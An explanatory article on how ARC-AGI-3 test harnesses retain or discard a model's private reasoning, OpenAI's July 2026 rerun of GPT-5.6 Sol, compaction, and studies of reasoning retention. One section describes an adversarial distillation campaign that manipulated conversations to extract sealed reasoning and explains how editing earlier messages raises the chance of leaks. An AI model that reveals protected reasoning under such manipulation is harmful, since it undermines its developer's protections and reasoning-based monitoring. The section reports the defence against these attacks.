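If the harness returns each frame as the result of a tool call, no new user message arrives, so the whole game is one turn and `current_turn` keeps all of the reasoning. If the harness sends each frame as a user message, the model loses its reasoning from earlier frames, even though it may see the same 64-by-64 grid.

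Under the rules OpenAI published in June, an older model such as GPT-5.5 could therefore also have kept its reasoning throughout a game. The tester would have had to build the game as a chain of tool calls and send back the reasoning items each time.

### How earlier reasoning gets into a request

`all_turns` has an effect only if the request has access to the earlier reasoning items. OpenAI warns that the setting "does not create reasoning items that are not already available". A harness can make them available in three ways.

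The simplest way to keep reasoning across turns is a parameter called `previous_response_id`. Every response has an ID, and OpenAI stores the response for 30 days by default. The harness sends the new frame with the ID of the last response, and OpenAI's servers supply the rest of the history, including the reasoning. OpenAI recommends this method for GPT-5.6 in its post on ARC-AGI-3. The harness can also attach every response to a stored conversation, which OpenAI keeps beyond 30 days.

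The remaining option is to replay the complete history. The harness saves every item the model returns, in order, adds the new frame at the end and sends everything again. Developers need this method if they have turned storage off or have a zero data retention agreement with OpenAI. The API then returns the reasoning in encrypted form, which the harness can store but cannot read. In June 2026 developers had to ask for the encrypted content in each request, but the API now includes it by default.

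ARC Prize would probably have needed full replay for its official tests. It requires a zero data retention agreement from every company whose models it tests on the hidden games, and OpenAI's guide treats requests under such an agreement as having no stored history. Full replay makes the harness a little more complicated, but the model can still keep its reasoning.

The official harness used none of these methods. *When the harness decides success* (2026), which analyzes the difference between ARC Prize's two harnesses, describes the Standard harness as sending back only the visible reply text. GPT-5.6 Sol's default of `all_turns` could not help it in the official test because the requests contained no earlier reasoning to restore. If those requests went through the Responses API, each response would have reported `all_turns` as the mode in effect, even though the model had no reasoning from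 earlier turns.

It is uncertain whether ARC Prize used the Responses API. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* says the dispute centers on whether ARC Prize used an older, completions-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's API already had. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, which documents the harness, lists OpenAI as a provider but doesn't specify the interface. OpenAI ended its post by advising developers to use the Responses API instead of its "legacy" Chat Completions API, which hints that ARC Prize used the older interface but doesn't confirm it.

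The choice of interface affects whether the comparison between companies was fair, but it matters less for explaining GPT-5.6 Sol's score, because the model would have lost its reasoning with either one. Chat Completions drops reasoning between calls, and the Responses API can restore it only if the harness stores it or refers back to it.

### Space and cost

How much room retained reasoning takes up depends on how long the model thinks on each move. If a frame takes $f$ tokens, a visible reply $v$ tokens and the reasoning for one move $r$ tokens, then at the start of move $n$ the context contains

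$$C_n = nf + (n-1)v$$

tokens under `current_turn`, leaving aside the opening instruction. Under `all_turns` it contains a further $(n-1)r$ tokens.

If each frame takes 4,000 tokens and the model reasons for 1,000 tokens per move, then by move 40 the frames take up 160,000 tokens and the earlier reasoning adds 39,000. At 10,000 tokens of reasoning per move, the earlier reasoning adds 390,000, more than twice as much as the frames. A harness that retains earlier reasoning will therefore fill the context window sooner, unless the model reasons less on each move or something shortens the history.

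Keeping reasoning also adds to the bill after the model has produced it. OpenAI charges for the earlier input of a conversation again with every request, even if the harness sends only an ID. Reasoning that the API puts back into the context presumably counts as input too. In the example with 1,000 tokens per move, the model would read

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 39) = 780{,}000$$

tokens of old reasoning over 40 moves, on top of about 3.3 million tokens of frames.

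Most of this should be cheap, because OpenAI charges less for the opening part of a request if it has recently processed and cached the same text. A harness that keeps everything and adds new frames at the end repeats the previous request almost exactly, so the discount should cover most of its input. OpenAI lists better cache efficiency as a second benefit of persisted reasoning. However, it charges GPT-5.6 users 1.25 times the normal input price for text it writes to the cache, so the saving depends on how often the harness reuses that text.

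### Why the reasoning is sealed

A developer can ask for a summary of the model's reasoning but can't see the reasoning itself. According to Coffey and Mital, this is because raw reasoning can contain false statements, or harmful content that the model would leave out of its answer, and because competitors could use it. They also quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that private reasoning could be useful for monitoring a model for signs that it is manipulating the user, for example. This monitoring only works if OpenAI doesn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and the company doesn't want to show users the unpolished result.

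The developer Sean Goedecke argues in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API* that the interface exists to help OpenAI hide reasoning. He has a point about the design. If OpenAI returned reasoning as ordinary text, any harness could save it and send it back like a visible reply, without sealed items or stored histories. OpenAI needs these features because it wants models to reuse their reasoning without anyone else reading it.

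### When the API removes reasoning

OpenAI's servers also check whether to accept a reasoning item that a harness sends back. OpenAI's current guide lists the changes that cause the API to remove an item.

| Change since the model produced the reasoning | Models affected |
|---|---|
| The developer switches to another model family | all |
| The developer switches to a less capable model in the same family | all |
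| Another organization sends the item, or a different user from another workspace | all |
| The request gives a different identifier for the end user | GPT-6.2 and later |
| Someone inserts or edits content before the reasoning item | GPT-6.2 and later |

GPT-5.6 therefore can't use reasoning from GPT-5.5, even under `all_turns`. It is less certain whether models in the same family can share reasoning, because the guide contradicts itself. One passage states that GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (the large, medium and small models of the family) can reuse each other's reasoning, but according to the list of removal reasons, switching from Sol to the less capable Luna would discard Sol's reasoning.

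For someone building a game harness, the rule about edited history is the most important. With GPT-6.2, if a harness rewrites earlier parts of the conversation, the API drops the reasoning that comes after the edit. Many harnesses do this to save space, for instance by replacing an old frame with a short description or by updating a list of known rules at the top of the conversation. Adding new frames at the end is safe, and deleting whole messages does not by itself trigger the rule, so a harness could still cut off the oldest part of a game. The rule did not yet exist when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Anthropic has a similar rule, and its *Preserved thinking* advises developers to only add to a conversation.

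The response includes an `input_transformations` field, which shows developers when the API removed an item and why. One possible reason is that the item came from an earlier turn and the model was using `current_turn`. A harness that never sends reasoning back gets no such warning because the API has nothing to remove.

### Protection against distillation

OpenAI says it has these rules to protect against distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. It calls distillation adversarial when people do it without permission. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract private reasoning from its models that had begun by the first week of July. The people behind it got the reasoning out by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking the encryption.

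Retaining reasoning makes this kind of attack easier because `all_turns` keeps reasoning from earlier turns in the context, where a new user message could get the model to repeat it. This can't happen under `current_turn`, which removes that reasoning. An attacker who can also rewrite the earlier messages can change the context around the old reasoning so that the model is more likely to reveal it. The rule about edited history prevents this by dropping the reasoning.

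OpenAI's post *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 20, 2026) presents distillation as a safety risk, particularly in cybersecurity. According to O'Shei's summary of the results, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also trained small models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. This supports the claim that the exact text is worth protecting, but it doesn't distinguish a safety motive from a commercial one, since a rival company would value the text for the same reason.

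O'Shei objects that users pay for these tokens and need them to trace what an agent did and why. In his view, the first sign that an autonomous process is going wrong often appears in its private reasoning, so people notice the problem later if that reasoning is hidden.

### When to choose `current_turn`

OpenAI recommends `all_turns` when a task's goals, assumptions and priorities stay the same from turn to turn, and `current_turn` when the earlier reasoning is no longer relevant. If a user finishes fixing a bug and then asks for help with an unrelated email, the earlier reasoning about the bug would only take up space. The developer doesn't have to delete it, because `current_turn` keeps the old reasoning items out of the model's context even if they stay in the stored or replayed history.

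The `all_turns` setting suits a single ARC-AGI-3 game because the game's rules stay the same and each level builds on the ones before it. Reasoning about one game is much less useful in the next, so a harness would normally start a new conversation for each game.

The advice is harder to apply when the model's assumptions were wrong from the start, as Claude Opus 4.7's were in ka59. A harness could switch to `current_turn` for a few moves so that the model looks at the game without its earlier reasoning, but it would have to use the model's actions to guess when to switch, because it can't read that reasoning.

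## OpenAI's rerun of July 2026

Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI reran the public ARC-AGI-3 games because GPT-5.6 Sol's official score puzzled them. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed using only screen images. It had also won a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. But it scored only 7.8% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

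The low score is less surprising given how ARC-AGI-3 differs from the other games. People have written many guides to Pokémon FireRed, and the cards in Slay the Spire 2 have text describing what they do, whereas ARC-AGI-3 games come with no explanation. The model also played Slay the Spire 2 in Codex, where OpenAI already retains reasoning and summarizes long histories. The difference in performance could therefore have come from the games or the harness. To find out which, OpenAI had to change the harness and keep the games the same.

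Bigio and Sanders started by watching some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, as ARC Prize had done with the two earlier models. They write that the model "didn't appear too bright". It spent a long time on each move and made little progress. They blame much of this on the discarded reasoning and the truncated history.

OpenAI then rebuilt the harness on the Responses API and made two changes. First, each request included the ID of the previous response, so the model got its earlier reasoning back. OpenAI reports that the model then thought for less time before each move, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and was much better at learning and at following a coherent strategy. Second, OpenAI replaced rolling truncation with compaction, after which the model kept more of what it had learned in long games and scored higher with fewer output tokens.

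### How compaction works

Compaction shortens a conversation by replacing old history with a summary. OpenAI's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, describes the process as it worked in April 2026, a few months before the rerun. The developer sets a threshold in tokens (200,000 in the guide's example, 175,000 in the rerun). Once the conversation crosses that threshold, OpenAI's servers produce a compaction item, remove older material from the context, and let the model continue. This all happens within a single request, so the harness doesn't have to pause the game or ask for a summary.

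The compaction item is encrypted, like a reasoning item. OpenAI says it carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens and isn't meant to be human-readable. A harness that uses response IDs can continue as before. A harness that replays the history itself has to add the compaction item to that history, and can then drop everything before it.

Suppose a frame takes 4,096 tokens and the model reasons for 1,000 tokens on each move. After 34 moves the conversation contains about 173,000 tokens, and the next frame takes it over the limit of 175,000. If the summary takes 5,000 tokens (OpenAI doesn't publish a typical size), about 33 more moves fit before the next compaction. A public game of average length takes 685 actions at the human baseline, so the conversation would be compacted about 20 times.

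The summary can include a rule from move 10 even on move 600, as long as each compaction keeps it. The model loses details such as the exact frames and the order of events. This matters most before it's clear which details are important. A summary might leave out that a small object changed color on level 1 for no apparent reason, and the model would have to discover this again if level 4 depended on it. A summary could also record a wrong guess as a fact after the frames that contradicted it are gone. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so such a mistake could last for the rest of the game. Outside researchers can't check how often this happens because they can't read the compaction items.

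Rolling truncation has the opposite weakness, because it keeps exact copies of the latest frames, up to about 42, and discards everything earlier. Just after a compaction, the model may have fewer exact frames than it would under truncation, but it still has some record of the whole game.

| | Rolling truncation | Compaction |
|---|---|---|
| What the harness or server removes | the oldest messages, a few at a time | much of the history at once |
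| What replaces it | nothing | an encrypted summary |
| Recent frames | exact | possibly only in summary form |
| Early discoveries | gone, unless the model copied them into newer notes | kept if the summary includes them |
| Size of the context late in a game | always close to the limit | drops after each compaction, then grows again |

OpenAI also mentions that models can do slightly worse when their context is nearly full, which is another disadvantage of truncation. Truncation deletes the oldest message only to make room for the next one, so once the context fills up, it stays nearly full for the rest of the game. In the example above, compaction reduces the context to about 9,000 tokens, including the current frame, and the context's average size is about half the limit.

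A harness could compact the context at better times than when it fills up. OpenAI's guide now includes a command that triggers compaction immediately. A game harness could use the command at the end of each level, when the model has just shown that it understands the rules so far and no longer needs most of the old frames. In describing the rerun, OpenAI mentions only the token limit as a trigger.

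### What a score of 38.3% means

At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. The new score is still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

OpenAI illustrates the improvement with a video of cd82, the painting game in which Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0%. On ARC Prize's leaderboard for that game, no frontier model had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness. This game can't account for much of the total, because going from 0% to 100% on one of the 25 games would add only 4 points.

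The total does show that the improvement was fairly broad. An average gain of 25 points across 25 games adds up to 625 points, and no game can gain more than 100, so at least seven games must have improved. The number is probably higher, because seven games alone would have had to gain an average of at least 89 points each.

It is harder to tell how the model earned those points. Because of the squared ratio in RHAE, a model can triple its score without cutting its actions to a third. If it finished exactly the same levels in both runs and reduced its actions by the same proportion on each, then leaving aside the caps, the ratio would be

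$$\frac{a_{\text{new}}}{a_{\text{old}}} = \sqrt{\frac{13.3}{38.3}} \approx 0.59$$

which is about 41% fewer actions. The model could also have raised its score by finishing more levels at the same speed. The table gives three hypothetical ways to get from 13.3% to 38.3%. Finished levels are counted by their weight in the score, and 1.5 means that the model took one and a half times as many actions as the human baseline.

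| What improved | Finished levels, by weight | Actions relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Only speed | 50% → 50% | 1.94 → 1.14 |
| Only the number of levels | 27% → 77% | 1.41 → 1.41 |
| Both | 30% → 51% | 1.50 → 1.15 |

The model finished levels in cd82 that it had not finished before, so the improvement was not only in speed. OpenAI's post doesn't give the levels finished or actions used in each game, so it is unknown exactly how much of the improvement came from finishing more levels and how much from speed.

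Most of the gain probably came from levels that GPT-5.6 Sol had not completed before. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it saw a more all-or-nothing pattern than it had expected. A frontier model that understands a game's mechanics usually plays it about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve games eventually but waste many more actions than people do. If GPT-5.6 Sol behaves the same way, it had more to gain from understanding games it had previously failed than from completing its old levels in fewer actions.

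The drop in output tokens is more informative about how much the model thought on each move, because output in these games is mostly private reasoning. If the total number of actions had fallen by 41% and the model had thought just as long about each, output would have fallen by a factor of 1.7. For output to fall by a factor of six, the model must also have written about 3.5 times less per move. This fits OpenAI's observation that the model stopped working out the game anew each time.

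The post doesn't give the cost of either run. The rerun used a sixth as many output tokens, but retained reasoning adds to the input, so the cost may not have fallen as much. When ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort with both kinds of harness, the run that retained reasoning and used compaction cost $17,332, about a third less than the other run's $26,098.

### How much each setting contributed

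To separate the effects of retained reasoning and compaction, OpenAI would have needed to publish four scores, one for each combination. It published two.

| | Rolling truncation | Compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning discarded | 13.3% | not published |
| Reasoning retained | not published | 38.3% |

OpenAI describes the changes one after the other and writes that the score went up when it enabled compaction, so it presumably had a score for retained reasoning alone. The post's text doesn't give that score. The post's animation compares only the two complete harnesses. The chart that The Decoder reproduced from the post also compares only those two, according to its caption. OpenAI's August guide for startups repeats the two harnesses' scores.

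Even all four scores might not give each setting a fixed share of the gain, because the settings affect each other. If the model reasons for 10,000 tokens per move and keeps that reasoning, a window of 175,000 tokens holds only about 12 moves, compared with 42 if it held only frames. With truncation, the model would then keep its reasoning but lose earlier moves much sooner. Compaction solves that problem, so it may help more when the harness also retains reasoning. Retaining reasoning may also help more with compaction, since a summary can include the model's earlier reasoning only if the harness has kept it.

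The start of each game offers a way to separate the effects of retained reasoning and compaction. For roughly the first 30 to 40 moves, depending on how much the model writes, neither harness has removed any frames, and compaction hasn't started. If GPT-5.6 Sol already played better in the rerun at that stage, the early improvement came from retained reasoning or some other difference between the harnesses, not from compaction. Some early levels are short enough to fit within those moves. In the game vc33, for example, *ARC-AGI-3* gives fewer than 5 actions for the first level and 50 for the sixth. OpenAI could make this comparison from the action logs of its two runs.

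ARC Prize's later test of GPT-6 Astra also changed both settings together, but it varied the reasoning effort, which gives some indirect evidence. These are the scores on the hidden games at the two lowest effort levels.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The Provider Adapter harness, ARC Prize's later program, retains reasoning and uses compaction. If an effort of "none" means that the model does no private reasoning, there was nothing to retain in that row, and the increase from 35.2% to 96.7% must come from compaction or another difference between the harnesses. This suggests that compaction can have a large effect.

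The Standard harness scores also suggest that reasoning matters. Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. Without private reasoning, it may have written its thoughts in the visible reply, which the harness kept. At low effort, it may have thought privately and lost the result after each move. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference, and each score comes from a single run, so this is only a guess. Astra is also a much stronger model than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its results can't be used to divide up Sol's 25 points.

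### What else differed between the runs

OpenAI's title attributes the gain to "two settings", but the two harnesses also had different text limits, which were 175,000 characters in the official harness and 175,000 tokens in OpenAI's. In ordinary English a token is several characters long, so the token limit would allow much more text. OpenAI says this made little difference because most of the text is game grids, in which each character is one token. That seems right for the grids. The token limit is more generous for the model's notes, but the retained reasoning now has to fit within it too.

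OpenAI also changed the format of the requests when it moved the harness to the Responses API. In its version, an action returns the number of the current level and the frame as text, and the model isn't told how it will be scored. In the post, OpenAI doesn't include the instruction it gave the model or say whether it matched ARC Prize's. A different instruction could matter, since ARC Prize had rewritten its own after seeing that GPT models left no notes.

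The limit on actions could lower a model's score considerably, because a model that is stopped on one level never reaches the rest. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the limit, five times the human baseline, has almost no effect on a model's score, since a level finished so slowly would earn less than 4% anyway. But that accounts only for the level where the model is stopped. In a six-level game, the last three levels have 15/21, or 71%, of the weight. Without the limit, a model that needed six times the baseline on level 3 and then understood the game could still have earned most of the points. OpenAI doesn't state whether it used the same limit. If it allowed more actions, some of the gain could have come from that.

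The post also doesn't give the number of runs. A lucky or unlucky result in one game can move the total by up to 4 points, so luck could make either score a few points too high or too low, but it is unlikely to produce a difference of 25 points.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look for problems with this test. It was explaining a low score by its own model, and it published the post five days after Claude Opus 5 set a new record of 30.2%. Bigio and Sanders mention an earlier case in which their models scored surprisingly low on another public benchmark and the tester's harness turned out to drop reasoning. A company is more likely to investigate a harness that makes its model look bad than one that makes it look good. This doesn't make the finding wrong, and ARC Prize's own test of GPT-6 Astra supports its direction.

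### Public and semi-private scores

OpenAI's post opens with scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.4% for GPT-5.5 without stating that both come from the semi-private games. The next two scores, 13.3% and 38.3%, are from the public games, where the score rose by a factor of 2.9. Comparing 7.8% with 38.3% misleadingly gives a fivefold improvement, because the games differ as well as the harness.

The Decoder made this comparison between 38.3% and 7.8%, and also wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Opus 5's 30.2%. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games, with the official harness and at high reasoning effort, so the two results differ in the games, the harness and the model.

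Adjusting Sol's semi-private score can't correct for this. If OpenAI's harness multiplied that score by 2.9 as well, it would be about 22%, below Opus 5. If it added 25 points instead, the score would be about 33%, above Opus 5. The public results don't show which estimate is closer. Even an accurate estimate would compare Sol with its reasoning retained to Opus 5 in the official harness. Finding out which model is better at these games would require testing both on the same set, with settings that suit each.

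In September, many reports made a similar mistake by comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Both scores are from the semi-private games, but Astra used the Provider Adapter harness and Sol used the Standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

Scores on the two sets are also hard to compare because *ARC-AGI-3* calls the public games easier, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* calls them harder and predicts higher semi-private scores. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games. If the same is true in OpenAI's harness, the model would have scored below 38.3% on the hidden games.

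Under the policy, ARC Prize also doubts a submitted result if its public and semi-private scores differ by more than 15 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3, or more than 3 on ARC-AGI-2. By that standard, a public score of 38.3% is compatible with a semi-private score between 23.3% and 53.3%, a range that includes Opus 5's 30.2%.

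## Why earlier reasoning helps in a game without instructions

GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher in OpenAI's July 2026 rerun, when it kept its earlier reasoning, but it isn't obvious why that reasoning should help. The model produced it using only the frames it had seen and what it had learned in training, so if it still has the frames, it could in principle produce the same reasoning again.

If the model can still see every frame and action, its earlier reasoning adds no new facts about the game and only saves the computation of inferring the rules again. If the harness has deleted some of those frames and actions, the earlier reasoning may also be the only remaining record of what the model learned from them.

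### Belief states

In a game invented to illustrate the difference, the player moves a blue square with four buttons. The screen shows a gray plate on the floor, a yellow door, a purple door and a white ring. Locked and open doors look the same, so the player has to walk into a door to find out whether it is open. The player isn't told that stepping on the plate swaps which door is open, or that the level ends when the square reaches the ring.

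By move 6 the player has walked through the yellow door and bumped into the purple one. The player considers three explanations of the plate equally likely: it swaps the doors, it opens both for good, or it is decoration. The table shows how the next few discoveries change these probabilities.

| Move | What happens | Swaps the doors | Opens both | Decoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The purple door blocks the square | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
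| 9 | The square steps on the plate | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 14 | The purple door lets the square through | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 20 | The yellow door blocks the square | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row of probabilities is part of a belief state. The term comes from the theory of decisions under partial observation, which deals with agents that can't see everything relevant to their choices. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026), a paper on ARC-AGI-3 agents, cites a 1998 article on this theory by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra.

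A belief state $b_t$ gives a probability to every state $s$ that the game might be in at move $t$. A state here includes the rules and the goal as well as the position of every object. When the agent takes action $a_t$ and sees the new frame $o_{t+1}$, it updates its belief:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto P(o_{t+1}\mid s', a_t)\,\sum_s P(s'\mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum gives the probability that the action would lead to each new state $s'$. The factor in front of it gives more weight to the states that would have produced the frame the agent saw. The symbol ∝ means that the agent then rescales the results to add up to 1.

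The new belief depends only on the old belief, the latest action and the latest frame. An agent with an up-to-date belief state could therefore delete all its old frames and play just as well. An agent that had kept all the frames but lost its belief state could start again from its initial beliefs and repeat every update. Let $h$ be the full record, $w$ the part that is still visible, and $R$ the old reasoning. Then

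$$P(s\mid h, R) = P(s\mid h), \qquad\text{but in general}\qquad P(s\mid w, R) \neq P(s\mid w)$$

By move 60 of the invented game, the official harness's window of at most 42 frames starts at about move 19. The model can still see the yellow door block the square on move 20, but not the step on the plate or the walk through the purple door, so all three explanations are possible again. To rule out two of them, the model would have to use actions to walk back to the plate and test both doors.

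A language model's reasoning is a rough belief state in words, though the model doesn't calculate these probabilities. For example, it may write that the plate seems to swap the doors and that the purple one should now be open. Some agent programs store their beliefs more explicitly. The agent in *Ego2World* (2026), which acts in simulated kitchens, records estimated object locations, known container states and the evidence for them, separately from the true state of the simulation.

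*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) objects that many ARC-like games don't require an agent to keep track of things it can't see. This is partly right, although the frame alone isn't always enough to identify a game position, since ARC Prize's validation software uses the frame together with a hidden state. The main unknowns in these games are the rules and the goal, which the theory treats like hidden objects. A correct belief about a rule also stays useful for longer than one about the current state. The plate swaps the doors for the whole game, but the belief that the purple door is open becomes false the next time the agent steps on the plate.

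### What a log of moves leaves out

A log of the invented game up to move 20 lists button names and frames. It contains the evidence against the idea that the plate opens both doors, but not the conclusion that the idea is wrong. The model can draw that conclusion again as long as it can see moves 9, 14 and 20, but it has to notice that these are the three frames out of twenty to compare.

The log also doesn't record the purpose of a test move. It shows that the square stepped on the plate on move 9, but not that this was a test or that the next step was to try the purple door. Without its earlier reasoning, the model might step on the plate again to see what it does. The second step would swap the doors back, the purple door would block the square, and the model could wrongly conclude that the plate is decoration.

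If the ring is behind the yellow door, the model may have a plan after move 20 to take the square back to the plate, step on it and return. When the square is halfway to the plate, the log shows it moving away from the ring but not why, so a model without its plan may turn around. The model can't recover the plan even from a complete set of frames, because they record the game, not the model's decisions. It can make a new plan, possibly one just as good, but it wastes moves if it keeps switching between good plans.

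Similarly, the model may have guessed on move 2 that the ring was the exit, but no frame confirms this until the level ends. When level 2 begins, the picture changes but the rule about the plate still holds. A model that has neither its reasoning nor the frames from level 1 has to relearn the rule while also learning whatever level 2 adds.

ARC Prize's replays of Claude Opus 4.7 include a possible case of this in ar25, the game with mirrored movement. In level 2, the model discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror axis, but then began inventing rules about punching holes and flipping. By then, the window started at step 186 or later, so it probably no longer included the frames from level 1.

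Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, studied when an agent still needs its old reasoning. Their agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and did coding, office, security and web tasks. They checked whether the agent's conclusions, such as plans and constraints, also existed outside its reasoning. If a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, they put the risk of later disruption, such as having to work something out again or make a new plan, at 67.3%. The risk was 36.2% once the agent had written the conclusion into code or a file, or a tool had returned it.

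These two figures may compare different kinds of moments in a task, but Wang and colleagues also found the same pattern in controlled tests. Deleting the agent's latest reasoning lowered its score, but clearing the reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code did not. When they hid feedback the agent had already seen, it used another interaction to get the same information. An ARC-AGI-3 player in the official harness has no files and can store its conclusions only in its replies.

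### Two toy calculations

The numbers in these two calculations are illustrations and don't come from an experiment. In the first, a model plays 100 moves and can see the whole record throughout. It needs 5,000 tokens to infer the rules and 1,000 to choose a move. If it infers the rules anew each time, it uses

$$100 \times (5{,}000 + 1{,}000) = 600{,}000$$

tokens. If it infers them once and keeps the result, it uses

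$$5{,}000 + 100 \times 1{,}000 = 105{,}000$$

This is 5.7 times less, which happens to be close to the sixfold drop in output tokens in OpenAI's rerun. Other plausible numbers give other ratios. If inferring the rules took only 1,000 tokens, the model would save about half. Real games also add rules as they go on. If the model needed another 5,000 tokens to infer new rules on each of six levels, the total with retained reasoning would be 130,000.

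Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Think or Remember*, measured a similar saving in ScienceWorld, a text game with elementary science tasks. They ran agents from the same point in a task, once with their earlier reasoning and once without. Three of four Qwen3 models (open models from the Chinese company Alibaba) used 1.7 to 1.9 times as much computation without the reasoning, with no clear change in the number of tasks solved. These figures assume the server can reuse its earlier processing of text the model wrote. Wisznia and colleagues also recalculated Qwen3-8B's runs for a server that reuses nothing, and found that the model would use only about a third as much computation without the reasoning as with it.

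If the model can work out the rules again from the record, retained reasoning should have little effect on accuracy. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested this with a small file system in which the agent must never move a locked file. Background events show that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent always sees the full history, so it can work out whether each file is locked, much as with the doors in the invented game.

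Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted without reasoning, and in about 2% when it reasoned before each command. Also keeping its earlier reasoning lowered the rate by only another 0.5 percentage points in eight-turn episodes, which could be chance, but from 4.6% to 1.7% in sixteen-turn episodes. Even with a complete record, redoing a long chain of inferences seems to produce more errors than continuing from an earlier result.

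A model may also redo the work by acting instead of thinking. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks with software tools, deleting the reasoning from earlier turns. In one task, Qwen3-8B needed 6 tool calls with its reasoning and 410 without it. It succeeded both times, so a test that counts only successes would show no difference. If these calls had been ARC-AGI-3 moves and the human baseline had been 6, ARC Prize would have stopped the model after 30. In another task, the model needed just one extra call without its reasoning.

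The second calculation is about consistency. Suppose the way from the plate to the ring takes ten moves, and all of them must follow from the correct rule. Each fresh inference is right with probability 0.9. If the model infers the rule anew before every move, the chance of ten correct moves in a row is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If it infers the rule once and keeps it, the chance is 0.9.

On average, nine out of ten moves follow the correct rule in both cases. Retaining the inference concentrates the errors in fewer runs without making the inference more accurate, so 90% of runs are entirely right and 10% entirely wrong. This helps when a plan needs a long series of consistent moves, but not when a single correct move is enough, because ten fresh attempts would almost certainly include one.

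The 35% also depends on the errors being independent. A model that looks at the same frames twice will often make the same mistake twice, and if it always did, both chances would be 90%. The real difference is probably between these two extremes. ARC Prize's replays suggest that GPT-5.5 was far from consistent. In ka59 it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but it never settled on that interpretation of the game.

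Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to show how much small improvements matter in long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the number of steps after which the chance of overall success falls to one half is about

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This is between 6 and 7 steps for $p = 0.9$ and about 69 for $p = 0.99$. The formula assumes that a single error ruins the task. An ARC-AGI-3 player can often undo a wrong move or walk back, though this takes extra actions.

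### What the model learned to expect in training

Another reason discarding reasoning should hurt performance, according to OpenAI, is that it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction. A harness that removes the reasoning therefore puts the model in a situation its training did not prepare it for.

A model that always has its earlier reasoning in training may have little reason to learn to write its plans in its visible replies. It may also get little practice at working out what it was trying to do from a bare list of button presses. This would explain why GPT models returned only the name of an action in ARC Prize's early tests. However, OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of models trained in different ways. OpenAI's explanation also fits GPT-5.6 better than GPT-5.5, which has `current_turn` as its default.

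The Chinese company MiniMax had made a similar argument about its model MiniMax-M2 in November 2025. It noticed that developers were not sending the model's reasoning back, and published scores to persuade them to do so. According to MiniMax (2025), retaining the reasoning raised the score from 67.2 to 69.4 on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), from 67.9 to 75.7 on GAIA (general assistant tasks), from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) and from 64 to 87 on Tau² (customer service with tools).

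MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), explains that the company had trained the model on examples that alternate between reasoning and action. The report lists software engineering among the areas with particularly large gains but gives no figures for the comparison. That claim doesn't fit the 2.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax also had an interest in the result, much as OpenAI did in July 2026.

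The study by Li and colleagues has no such connection to the companies whose models it uses. It tests eight open models on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of how well models use software tools. The table shows the success rates of six of the models.

| Model | Reasoning retained | Earlier reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
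| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

The three models with 32 billion parameters range from almost no loss to almost total failure, so size doesn't explain these differences. Missing facts don't explain them either, because every model still had access to its past actions and their results. In one task, Baichuan-M2-32B made a single tool call and then stopped, although it had solved the same task in four calls when its earlier reasoning was kept.

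Training could explain at least part of the pattern. The Qwen3 models' standard chat format removes earlier reasoning by default, so they presumably learned to work without it, and they lost almost nothing when it was removed. Li and colleagues suggest looking at how the models were trained but did not do so.

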